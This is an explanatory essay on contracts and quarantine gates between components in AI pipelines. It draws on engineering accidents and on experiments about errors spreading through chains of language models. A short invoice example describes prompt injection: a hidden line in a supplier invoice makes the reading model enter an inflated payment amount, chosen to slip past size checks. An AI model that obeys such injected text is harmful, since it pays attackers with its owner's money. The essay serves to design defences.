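# Contracts and quarantine between AI components

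## Components, handoffs and contracts

Many AI systems consist of several parts that feed one another. For example, one model reads a document, another plans what to do about it, and a program carries out the plan. A component is any part of such a system with its own inputs and outputs, whether a model, a tool such as a search engine, or an ordinary program. A handoff is the moment when one component's output becomes another's input. The first component is the producer and the second is the consumer. A component in the middle of a chain is the consumer in one handoff and the producer in the next.

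Handoffs matter for safety because the consumer usually acts on what arrives. A mistake that would be harmless on a screen, where a person could ignore it, can become a payment or a steering command when another component acts on it.

### Where handoffs occur

*A Typed Language for Agent Coordination* (Waites, 2026) gives the example of a small system for writing job applications, in which language models hand work to one another. One model, the composer, drafts a letter from a CV and some notes. Another, the checker, compares the draft with the CV and notes and outputs a record containing a verdict, a commentary and the draft. Drafts that pass go to a third model, the critic, which scores how compelling the letter is. The critic never sees the CV, so if the checker passes a draft with an invented degree, no later step can catch it.

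In a handoff from model to program, ordinary code consumes the model's output. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 40 open-source agent programs, gives the example of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, in which the model chooses a tool and the surrounding program runs it.

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic* (2026) describes driving software in which a perception module turns camera and laser data into a list of surrounding objects and their predicted states. The planning modules work from that list, and their output controls the steering, throttle and brake. In *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Graebener, Incer and Murray (2025) illustrate how this handoff can fail with a scenario loosely based on tests of Alice, Caltech's entry in a 2007 competition for driverless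 cars. In the scenario, Alice braked as it approached an intersection where other cars were already waiting. The braking tilted its laser scanners towards the ground, and they briefly stopped detecting the other cars. When Alice stopped, the scanners detected the cars again, but the software treated them as new arrivals. The planner then applied a sensible rule about order of arrival to incorrect information, and Alice drove into the intersection out of turn.

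### Two ways of crossing a domain

The two sides of a handoff may differ in vocabulary, units and assumptions. One program may read an invoice date of 03/04/2027 as 3 April and another as 4 March, though neither has a bug. Schuler, in *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components*, argues that such gaps are common where a learned component, whose behavior comes from data, feeds one that works by explicit rules. The learned component passes on a score or a label, but nobody has written down what the receiving component may assume about it, such as whether a score of 0.9 means that the object is really there nine times in ten, how old the observation may be, or whether both components mean the same thing by "pedestrian". Schuler's work is still a research plan, and it supports this diagnosis with earlier literature and argument, not with its own measurements. Some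 builders make part of this information explicit. The driving system in *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores observation times and validity along with the objects it tracks, and checks that observations are current and sufficient for the task.

The two sides may also differ in how far the system's owner can trust them. Anyone with an e-mail address can send a company an invoice, while the program that pays invoices has access to the company's bank account. A model sits between the two, and text in the data it reads can steer it. Such text is called a prompt injection when the model follows it as if it were an instruction. The model then produces the output the sender wanted, in the company's own format.

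Making sure that components interpret data the same way is a separate problem from deciding whether to trust the data. Two programs can disagree about units even if the same team wrote and fully trusts both, and an attacker can write a record that uses every term exactly as the consumer expects.

### An invoice and four ways to get it wrong

In this example, a company has automated its bill payments. A model reads each supplier invoice and passes a record to a payment program, which pays without human approval. The record has five fields: supplier, amount, currency, due date and source passage, which is the invoice text the model took the figures from. An invented supplier, Harlow Paper, sends an invoice with the line "Total due: EUR 1,480.00 by 30 January 2027". The correct record contains Harlow Paper, 1480.00, EUR and 30 January 2027, and quotes that line. The payment program could instead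 receive four kinds of bad output.

| Kind | What the model emits | Where the fault shows |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed | An amount of "about fifteen hundred" | In the record itself |
| Incomplete | A record without a due date, or one record for a file that held two invoices | The missing date shows in the record, the missing invoice only in the file |
| Plausible but wrong | An amount of 1840.00, with two digits swapped | Only on comparison with the invoice |
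| Hostile | An amount of 14800.00, because a hidden line in the invoice told the model to enter it | On comparison with the visible invoice, if the reader making the comparison ignores the hidden line |

Malformed output is the easiest to catch, because it can be checked against a schema, a machine-readable description of the permitted fields and values. Incomplete output is harder to catch because the gap may leave no trace. If the output covers only the first of two invoices, for example, that invoice's record can still be correct in every field. A plausible error has the right form and a reasonable value, so a program that sees only the record cannot tell whether the amount should be 1840.00 or 1480.00.

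Hostile output may look just like a plausible error. An honest misreading can produce any value, so a rough check on the size of payments will stop some of these errors by luck, but a dishonest sender can learn which records pass the check and choose values that will pass too.

### Hoare's triple and Meyer's contracts

A contract is a stated agreement on what the producer must deliver and what the consumer may assume. The idea goes back to attempts to prove programs correct. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), introduced a notation that textbooks now usually write as

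{P} C {Q}

Here C is a program or any other component, P is the precondition, and Q is the postcondition. The triple asserts that if P is true when C starts, Q will be true when C finishes. (Hoare wrote P{Q}R, with Q for the program.)

One of Hoare's examples is a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. Its postcondition is that the quotient q and the remainder r satisfy x = r + y × q, with r smaller than y. Hoare proved this in twelve lines from the text of the program and the axioms of arithmetic. The triple covers only runs that finish, so it remains true even if y is zero and the loop never ends. A component can therefore hang forever without violating this kind of contract.

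Triples can be joined. Let the producer satisfy {P₁} C₁ {Q₁} and the consumer {P₂} C₂ {Q₂}. One of Hoare's rules allows a postcondition to give way to anything it logically implies. Another allows two programs to run in sequence if the result proved for the first is the precondition of the second. Together they yield:

if Q₁ implies P₂, then {P₁} C₁; C₂ {Q₂}

The basic rule for a handoff is that the producer's postcondition must imply the consumer's precondition. Suppose the reading model's postcondition is that the amount has two decimals, and the payment program's precondition is that the amount is positive and has two decimals. The first does not imply the second. If Harlow Paper sends a credit note, the model correctly reports −1480.00, and the payment program receives a value that its author never guaranteed it would handle.

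Hoare used preconditions and postconditions to prove programs correct. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, turned them into a working method for programmers, with a Paris courier as the model. The client must hand over a package that weighs at most 5 kilograms and measures at most 2 meters in any dimension, and pay 100 francs. In return, the courier must deliver it within four hours. Each side's obligation is the other's benefit, and the courier need not deal with packages that are too heavy or unpaid. In software, the client is the code that makes a call and the supplier is the routine that answers it. Meyer also states the handoff rule in these terms. If a program calls s and then r, and the postcondition of s implies the precondition of r, the program needs no test in between.

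### Who is at fault

Under Meyer's rule, a broken precondition is a bug in the client, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the supplier. In the invoice example, the payment program is the supplier, so if a record arrives without a due date, the fault lies with the side that sent it. If a correct record leads to two payments, the fault lies with the payment program. The credit note is an awkward case because the model met its contract, and the payment program's contract didn't cover negative amounts. The fault there lies with whoever connected the two without comparing their contracts.

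In a longer chain, the fault has to be traced backwards from the failed output. Graebener and colleagues work through a three-component system whose final output should never exceed 2 but is 3. The last component broke its guarantee, but it is not to blame for this failure, because its contract assumed an input of at most 5 and it received 7. The 7 came from a component whose contract guaranteed an output of at most 3 and whose own input met its assumptions, so that component is at fault. Applied to their model of Alice, the same procedure needed to check 50 of 656 component-level statements and traced the failure to the perception component, which had not reported the waiting cars.

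Graebener and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the method. It starts from a visible failure of the whole system, so it misses two faults that cancel each other out. And once a component receives input that breaks its assumptions, the contract permits any behavior, so it can't be used to tell whether that component was also faulty.

### Why a model weakens the scheme

All of this depends on the producer's postcondition holding. For ordinary code, programmers can in principle prove that from the program's text, as Hoare argued. Few go that far. *Building bug-free O-O software*, Eiffel Software's introduction to Meyer's method, says that realistic proof tools were lacking and recommends checking contracts while the program runs, as a form of testing. A violation still means a bug in the text, which someone can find and repair. For this reason, Eiffel Software's tutorial on the Eiffel programming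 language says developers can usually turn the checks off, or keep only those on preconditions, when they release the finished system. In a correct program, the checks would never find a violation. Meyer also warns against testing the same condition on both sides of a call, because redundant tests add complexity and more places for bugs.

The reason for this advice does not hold for calls to a language model. As Weng and colleagues put it, the postcondition of such a call holds only where the program checks it, never by construction. The calling code does not fix the model's behavior, which varies from run to run and which the input can steer. Tests can sample that behavior but cannot establish it. A prompt can instruct the model to report the exact total, but the instruction fails whenever the model errs or injected text overrides it. If a developer switches off the check on the model's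 reply, nothing else ensures that the postcondition holds.

The same weakness affects replacement. Hoare pointed out that a programmer can always replace one subroutine with another that satisfies the same criterion. A company that replaces its invoice model with a newer one may get different behavior, even though the calling code hasn't changed.

A model's reply calls for much the same treatment as a user's keystroke, even though the model sits inside the system. Eiffel Software restricts contracts to relations between software modules and excludes those between a module and a person or an outside device. In lecture slides on the method, Gotshalks (2009) gives the example of a routine that requires the user to press a numeric key, and calls this wishful thinking because the user may press anything. Gotshalks instead puts an input subsystem at the edge to convert unreliable messages from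 the world into reliable ones, and uses contracts for everything behind it.

The comparison fails at one point, because a program can check whether a key is numeric from the key alone but cannot check whether 1480.00 is the right amount from the number alone. *Soteria* (2026), a framework for LLM agents, attaches to each tool a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its inputs and outputs together. The invoice model needs this kind of postcondition, because "the amount equals the total on the invoice" refers to both the record and the document. Checking it requires reading the invoice again, which may take another model.

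Developers have applied contracts to groups of models, with mixed gains. In *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) gave each model in a software team a list of required inputs as its precondition and a list of required outputs as its postcondition. Failures fell from 112 to 34 in their best comparison and from 48 to 44 in their weakest. They introduced fixed message formats and staged verification at the same time and did not measure the contracts separately, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the contracts. The contracts required only that an item such as a review log be present, so a log full of errors would satisfy them.

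Contracts and quarantine address these difficulties. A contract specifies what must be true of a model's output before the consumer may rely on it. A quarantine step, or airlock, withholds the output from the consumer until it passes a check at the handoff, called a gate.

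## Accidents in which one component acted on another's bad output

Engineers built systems whose parts relied on one another's output long before anyone connected language models together. Investigators' reports on five accidents between 1996 and 2024, none involving a language model, are detailed enough to identify what the producer emitted, how the consumer interpreted it, and which check could have prevented the accident.

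### Ariane 5: diagnostic data read as flight data

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the loss to a handoff between two computers (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996). An inertial unit (the producer) measured the rocket's orientation and movement, and the on-board computer (the consumer) used those measurements to steer the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two inertial units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby.

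The fault began inside the inertial units. Their software converted a number called the horizontal bias from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit format, which can hold no value above 32,767. During the flight the number grew too large, and the conversion raised an error. The specification required a unit to respond to any error by reporting the failure on the data link, saving a record of it and shutting down its processor. The standby unit, which ran the same code, had stopped for the same reason one data cycle (72 milliseconds) earlier.

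The on-board computer therefore had no working unit to switch to. The active unit sent it data that included a diagnostic bit pattern, which the computer interpreted as flight data. Any string of bits can be read as a number, so the pattern did not halt the calculation. The computer swung the nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. The force of the air tore off the boosters, and their separation triggered the self-destruct system.

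The programmers had found seven variables that could overflow in a conversion, and they protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the processor and partly because they reasoned that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This reasoning was wrong for the horizontal bias, because the software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, and Ariane 5 picks up much more horizontal speed early in its flight. The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off, but the project had kept it running for the first 40 seconds of flight because of an old Ariane 4 requirement.

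In contract terms, the conversion had a precondition that the unit's specification did not state: a limit on horizontal speed. The Inquiry Board wanted to make declaring such limits mandatory for every mission-critical device. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification, so nobody could compare the trajectory with the limit. Tests didn't reveal the fault because simulations of the complete flight replaced the inertial units with software. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault.

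Shutting down a unit after an error works for a random hardware fault because the other unit takes over. It did not help here, because both units had the same design fault and the rocket could not fly without their data. The Board suggested that the units could have kept sending their best estimate of the rocket's orientation.

### Mars Climate Orbiter: the right number in the wrong unit

Ariane's on-board computer received data that did not describe the flight. Mars Climate Orbiter was a weather satellite that NASA launched towards Mars in December 1998. Its navigators received real thruster figures, but in the wrong unit.

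Mars Climate Orbiter controlled its orientation with flywheels and periodically fired small thrusters to remove the momentum that built up in them. Each firing also changed the spacecraft's path slightly. Software on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file, which navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used to calculate the trajectory. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains that the interface specification required newton-seconds, but the file contained pound-force seconds.

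A pound-force is the weight of one pound, or 0.4536 kilograms, under standard gravity:

1 lbf = 0.4536 kg × 9.807 m/s² ≈ 4.45 N

Suppose a firing had an impulse of 10 pound-force seconds, or 44.5 newton-seconds. The file would contain 10, and the navigation software would read it as 10 newton-seconds, about 22% of the true value. At the spacecraft's launch mass of 629 kilograms, the firing would change its speed by about 7.1 centimeters per second (44.5 / 629), but the navigators would calculate about 1.6 (10 / 629).

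Each error was small, but there were many of them. Sunlight pressing on the spacecraft's asymmetrical solar array kept building up momentum, so the thrusters had to fire 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected. The navigators planned a first pass 226 kilometers above Mars, but a later calculation with corrected figures put it at 57 kilometers, below the minimum survivable altitude of 80. NASA lost contact on 23 September 1999 and discovered the unit error six days later.

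This handoff had a written contract that specified the correct unit. But the investigators found that the developers of the ground software had not properly used the contract in development or testing, and that nobody appeared to have tested the software end to end. A later case study, NASA (2009), also blamed a verification process that had not confirmed the software met its requirements. A format check would not have caught the error, because 10 is a valid number in either unit.

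Format errors delayed the discovery. For the first four months of the flight, they kept the navigators from using the file, so the navigators worked from the contractor's e-mails about when the thrusters fired. The engineers had fixed the format by April 1999, and within a week it was clear that the file understated the effect of the firings. The cause was hard to find because the navigators could directly measure only speed along the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and most of the thrust acted at right angles to that line. The navigators reported the discrepancies informally instead of using the project's procedure for anomalies.

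The navigators could have compared the file with results from the spacecraft's own software, which calculated the same firings in the correct unit and sent the results to Earth. But they did not know this until long after launch. The investigators thought an early comparison with the tracking data might have uncovered the problem.

The invoice record avoids part of this problem by storing the currency in a separate field. If the producer had stored a unit with each thruster figure, the navigation software could have converted or rejected the figure, unless the unit label was also wrong.

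### CrowdStrike: a validator with the wrong contract

The orbiter's handoff lacked a working gate. The security company CrowdStrike had one that ran as designed, but in July 2024 it passed a file that crashed customers' computers. CrowdStrike's sensor, a program that watches for attacks, runs partly in the core of the Windows operating system. Between software releases, the company sends files of detection rules to the sensor. A program called the Content Validator checks the files before the company sends them, and the sensor's Content Interpreter applies the rules.

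According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the fault dated from February 2024, when the company added a rule type for attacks that abuse the ways Windows programs communicate. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor code gave the interpreter only 20 values. The validator checked new rules against the definition, so it could pass a rule that needed a 21st value.

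Wildcards kept the mismatch hidden. A rule contains a pattern for each field, and a wildcard is a pattern that matches anything, so the interpreter did not need to look up a value for field 21 when the rule had a wildcard there. Every rule in the company's fixed set of 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in that field. The first rules that customers received did too, and all of them worked. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) dates the first release to 5 March, after a successful stress test, and three more to between 8 and 24 April.

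On 19 July, the company released a new version of the rule file, Channel File 291, in which one rule had a specific pattern in field 21. The interpreter looked for the twenty-first value, read past the end of the list, and crashed the computer. About 99% of the Windows sensors were back online by 29 July.

The error broke the handoff rule from Hoare and Meyer because the validator's guarantee did not imply the interpreter's requirement. The validator guaranteed that no rule needed a value for a field beyond the 21st, but the interpreter could handle only rules that needed none beyond the 20th. The two conditions differ only for rules that need the 21st field, and for more than four months neither the tests nor the released rules included one.

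A validator is therefore a component with its own contract, which it can break. The same could happen with the invoices if the company adds the currency field to its schema and updates the gate but not the payment program, which still pays every amount in euros. As long as all suppliers bill in euros, the payments would be correct and the gate would seem to work. The first invoice in dollars would also pass the gate, and the program would pay it in euros.

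CrowdStrike responded by adding checks at several points. Its build tools now compare the number of fields in the definition with the number the code supplies. The interpreter checks that a value exists before reading it, and new tests put a specific pattern in every field. The company also releases new rules to a small group of computers first. The interpreter's check would have prevented the crash, although it is the kind of duplicate test that Meyer advised against, because the validator was supposed to have already confirmed that the value existed.

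### The Uber test car: a pedestrian without a history

Components in a driving system pass outputs to one another many times a second, and what the receiving component needs often depends on earlier outputs. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator in the driver's seat, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the software had recorded.

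The perception software detected objects and classified them as vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles or "other". A path predictor then used each object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle, to estimate where it would go. Whenever the perception software changed an object's class, the predictor stopped using the object's earlier positions. The perception software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and kept changing her class.

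| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
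| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and on a collision course |

After each change, the predictor had only the object's current position, and calculating speed across a road takes at least two positions. The predictor could not link the object classified as a bicycle at 2.6 seconds to the one classified as a vehicle at 4.2 seconds, or determine that this single object had been moving steadily towards the car's lane. As in the scenario with Caltech's car Alice, the software treated a known object as a new one.

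Keeping the object's history would not have been enough by itself. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the predictor had some history again, but it combined that history with the goal assigned to a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted travel along the lane. The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributed to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its class changes.

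Uber's software recognized the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to avoid the collision within its braking limits. It also suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, because Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. It then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, which was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

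The bad handoff was only one of the causes. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB also criticized Uber's safety culture and its supervision of operators, including the decision to remove a second operator from the test cars.

### The Cruise robotaxi: a frontal impact recorded as a side impact

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 involved a similar handoff, this time of a wrong position. A human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 meters), according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), a reconstruction based on the investigation reports.

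The consultancy Exponent examined the second movement in an engineering report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. Software that tracked objects passed the pedestrian's position to a collision detection system, which chose the car's response. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only her raised leg, so the tracking data placed her beside the car when she was in front of it. The collision detection system therefore classified the collision as a side impact and told the car to pull over to the outermost lane. It would have ordered an emergency stop for a frontal impact.

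The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the location as a place to stop. Exponent named the wrong impact location as the root cause of the second movement and the map error as a contributing factor.

Cruise's collision software treated everything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian, including objects it could not classify. This protected it against a wrong class, so the unstable classification that mattered in Tempe had no effect on its response here. It still relied on the object's position being correct.

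Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered all 950 units of the driverless software, estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It also described an update that would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. Koopman argues for a stricter rule, under which the car would not have moved again without at least an override from a remote operator, because it had lost track of a pedestrian it had recently detected and who had probably been struck. Such a rule would fail closed, since the car would stay where it was when the software could not account for someone.

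A car that stays put can also block the road or other vehicles, and Cruise had designed the pullover to reduce danger and disruption to traffic. Still, there is a strong case for waiting right after the car hits something that may be a pedestrian, when moving may cause a severe injury and a short delay would let a person look at the video. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over by then.

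Separate software that monitored the wheels eventually stopped the car. The pedestrian's body had made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others, and the software registered a fault. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

### A hospital query with a believable answer

Detailed public accounts are harder to find for systems built on language models, and much of the evidence on how errors spread through them comes from controlled experiments. One account, from the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, is weaker evidence than an investigation report because it is the company's own and may be an illustration rather than a real incident.

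Thoughtworks' *How data agents fail and why it's a context problem* describes an AI agent that miscalculated a hospital readmission rate, the share of discharged patients who return. The agent first had to work out which insurance plans to include. It reduced them to the one label they shared, Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, and then wrote a database query that selected patients by this label. The query ran without error and returned data in the expected form, and the agent presented a plausible but wrong rate to one decimal place.

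Thoughtworks divides the work into six steps and lists controls for five of them, such as query review, type checks and row-count checks. It lists none for the step that went wrong, in which the agent decided what the question referred to. The query matched the agent's interpretation, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error. To catch it, a reviewer would have had to check the original question and the meaning of the plans, just as a reviewer would need the invoice to see that 1840.00 should have been 1480.00.

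The table sorts the six cases by the kind of bad output. It has no row for hostile output because none of the cases involved an attacker.

| Kind | Case | What the producer emitted | What the consumer relied on | Missing or faulty check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed | Ariane 5 | A diagnostic bit pattern | That it was flight data | A range check before the conversion, and a way to tell diagnostic data from flight data |
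| Incomplete | CrowdStrike | 20 values for a rule that needed 21 | That a twenty-first value existed | A correct field count in the validator, and a check in the interpreter |
| Incomplete | Uber | A new class without the object's earlier positions | That a position and a class were enough to predict a path | A rule that an object keeps its history when its class changes |
| Plausible but wrong | Mars Climate Orbiter | Impulse in pound-force seconds | That the unit was newton-seconds | An end-to-end test against the interface specification |
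| Plausible but wrong | Cruise | A position beside the car | That the pedestrian was there | Confirmation of the position before the car moved again |
| Plausible but wrong | Readmission query | The label "Medicare" | That the label matched the plans in question | A check of the agent's reading against the original question |

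## How a wrong output spreads through a chain of models, and where a check stops it

The consumers in these accidents were ordinary programs, which had little means of detecting wrong input. A language model might do better, because a developer can give it the source material along with the previous model's message. If the two conflict, the model can rely on the source. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that this works only some of the time, and that a check's position in the chain affects how much it can catch.

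### Correct answers replaced by wrong ones

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, studied a single handoff between two models. The producer answered a question and explained its reasoning. The consumer received the same question and the evidence needed to answer it. The researchers kept that evidence fixed and compared the consumer's answers without the producer's message, with the original message, and with a version rewritten to argue for the opposite conclusion.

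The 750 questions came from five benchmarks. BIRD tests writing database queries, another benchmark tests reading comprehension, and the other three require combining facts from several passages. Five consumer models answered every question. A consumer counted as able to answer a question alone if it was right in at least two of three runs without a message, which was true in 2,667 cases. With the message, the consumers got 297 of these wrong (11.1%). Across combinations of model and benchmark, the rate ranged from under 2% to 32%, with the highest rate for Kimi K2.6 on BIRD.

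The consumers were usually copying the producer. Gong and colleagues examined 82 of the lost answers, from five combinations of model and benchmark, and in 77 of them the consumer had switched to the producer's specific wrong answer. Messages also helped on many questions that the consumer could not answer alone. For consumers that had the evidence, help and harm nearly cancelled out on average.

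The rewritten messages show that the conclusion itself influences the answer. On HotpotQA, a benchmark built from Wikipedia pages, accuracy on the questions that the producer had answered correctly was 91% without a message, 96% with the original message and 57% with the opposite conclusion. A stricter test changed only the final answer and at most one sentence that stated it. On two of the fact-combining benchmarks, this made gpt-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 switch to the wrong answer in 11% to 25% of cases. Kimi K2.6 rarely switched, and on BIRD the small edit had almost no effect on any model.

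Labeling the message "unverified tool output", or giving no source, made no detectable difference on HotpotQA, so the consumers were not simply deferring to a teammate. Telling the consumer to prioritize the evidence did not help, and neither did letting it answer before it saw the message. Consumers that made a second attempt at the question without a message rarely changed a correct answer, so the second attempt itself was not what made consumers abandon correct answers.

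Two annotators read the written reasoning from 60 cases in which DeepSeek-V3.2 or Kimi K2.6 gave up a correct answer. In nearly all of them, the reasoning cited relevant evidence before the consumer model followed the producer's message. One question asked which of two directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, was from the United States. The evidence gave Hong Kong as Wang's birthplace and Connecticut as Richter's. DeepSeek's reasoning included these facts and a remark that the producer "oddly picks Wayne Wang", but it then chose Wang too, "for consistency". Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably prevent such switches.

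In decision theory, extra information cannot hurt someone who is free to ignore it, so these models evidently could not fully ignore a message once they had read it. Gong and colleagues could not determine whether a consumer drops its own reasoning or considers both inputs but gives the message too much weight. Written reasoning cannot settle this, because it does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. The results favor withholding a suspect message from the consumer over asking the consumer to be careful with it.

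### When withholding a message does more harm than good

Withholding messages can also lower accuracy, because most producers are right much of the time. With gpt-4o-mini as the consumer, removing a wrong message raised accuracy by 10.9 percentage points on BIRD and by 1.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA, one of the fact-combining benchmarks. Removing a correct message lowered it by 20.7 and 25.4 points, respectively.

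Whether a gate helps therefore depends on its precision, the share of flagged messages that really are wrong. If p is the precision, the gate breaks even when

p × gain = (1 − p) × loss, or p = loss / (loss + gain)

For BIRD, this gives 20.7 / (20.7 + 10.9), or about 66%, and for 2WikiMultihopQA, 25.4 / (25.4 + 1.7), or about 94%. Below these values, the gate does more harm than good.

Gong and colleagues tried Gemini 2.5 Pro as the detector. On BIRD, 56 of the 61 messages it flagged were wrong (92% precision), and removing the flagged messages raised accuracy from 40% to 46%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, only 7 of the 20 messages it flagged were wrong, and removing them lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 73.0%. These changes in accuracy are uncertain because the tests used 150 and 120 questions, respectively.

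The detector's false-alarm rate was only somewhat higher on 2WikiMultihopQA, where it wrongly flagged 13 of 104 correct messages (12.5%), than on BIRD, where it wrongly flagged 5 of 58 (8.6%). The producer's error rate differed more, at 61% on BIRD and 13% on 2WikiMultihopQA. When errors are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than errors caught, so a better producer can lower a gate's precision.

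A gate's break-even point depends on what happens to an output after the gate flags it. Suppose the model reading invoices gets 1 in 100 wrong, and a gate catches 90% of the wrong records but also flags 5% of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 invoices, it would flag 90 wrong records and 495 correct ones, a precision of 15%. If the company discarded every flagged record, it would leave 495 correct invoices unpaid. If it only delayed those payments until someone looked at the invoice, the same gate might well be worth having.

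Removing a message also discards whatever was useful in it. In one test, Kimi K2.6 was the producer and gave 87 wrong answers. The messages containing them lowered the consumer's accuracy by 22.8 points on the 18 questions the consumer could answer alone, but raised it by 19.1 points on the other 69. In most cases where a message with a wrong conclusion helped, the correct answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning.

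Among repairs that kept the message, telling the consumer exactly where the error was helped most. A general warning helped less, and a wrong location did not help at all. But the researchers could point to the error because they already knew the answers, whereas a deployed gate would have to find it.

These results come from favorable conditions. The consumers had complete and correct evidence, the questions had short answers that could be scored, and there was only one handoff. The rates could be quite different with poor evidence or a longer chain.

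### One false figure in a finance pipeline

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed errors through a chain of four models. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency. Each later model receives only the previous model's text, so, unlike the consumers in the override study, it cannot compare a figure with the filing.

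Singh and Pawar give an example involving Boeing's cost of goods sold. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the researcher reports $71.2 billion. The analyst uses this figure to calculate a false cost increase of 8.3% in a year. The writer explains that Boeing faced "significant cost headwinds" because of supply chain disruptions, though the increase did not happen. The reviewer finds the report well reasoned and approves it.

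In the experiment, a program altered two or three figures in the researcher's output for each of 140 questions, 346 figures in all. It moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Two detectors then examined each model's output. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to the right answers, and a program compared numbers with reference values.

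| Model in the chain | What it writes | Errors GPT-4o detected | Errors the number matcher detected | Errors at least one detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Figures from the filing | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | Changes and ratios | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | A report in prose | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | The approved report | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest drop came at the first handoff. Singh and Pawar attribute it to the change in form. A checker can look up a cost of $71.2 billion in the filing, but it has to repeat the calculation to check a growth rate, and a phrase about cost headwinds contains no number.

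This is plausible, but it may not explain the whole drop, because some false figures probably disappeared along the way, and a detector cannot find a figure that the writer left out. When the researchers later ran the chain with another model and no checks, about 39% of the false figures were missing from the final report.

A stronger detector catches more errors but still misses some. Singh and Pawar gave the researcher's output to four other models, again without reference values. Their detection rates ranged from 51% for Llama 3 70B to 87% for Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger and newer model. All four detected false percentages more often than false dollar amounts. A large company's costs could easily be 15% higher than they are, so an inflated amount doesn't look wrong on its own. A model that sees only the invoice record has the same difficulty with 1840.00.

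### What the gates contributed

In another experiment, Singh and Pawar built the chain with Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared three versions. One had no check, one had a check after the last model, and one had a gate at each of the three handoffs. All the checks used a number matcher with reference values.

| Version | False figures still in the final report | Reports without a false figure |
|---|---|---|
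| No check | 60.7% | 26 of 140 |
| Check at the end | 58.4% | 28 of 140 |
| Gate at each handoff | 16.2% | 96 of 140 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the versions also differed in what a check could do. A gate marked a false figure and passed a correction to the next model, but the end check could only record the error because no model came after it to change the report. Reports with an end check were therefore no better protected than those with no check, and the 2.3-point gap between them is probably due to chance.

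An end check that held back the reports it flagged might have done much better. In the earlier experiment, the number matcher detected 91.9% of the errors in the researcher's output and still detected 67.1% in the reviewer's. The case for early gates depends on that difference, which is substantial but much smaller than the difference between 58.4% and 16.2%.

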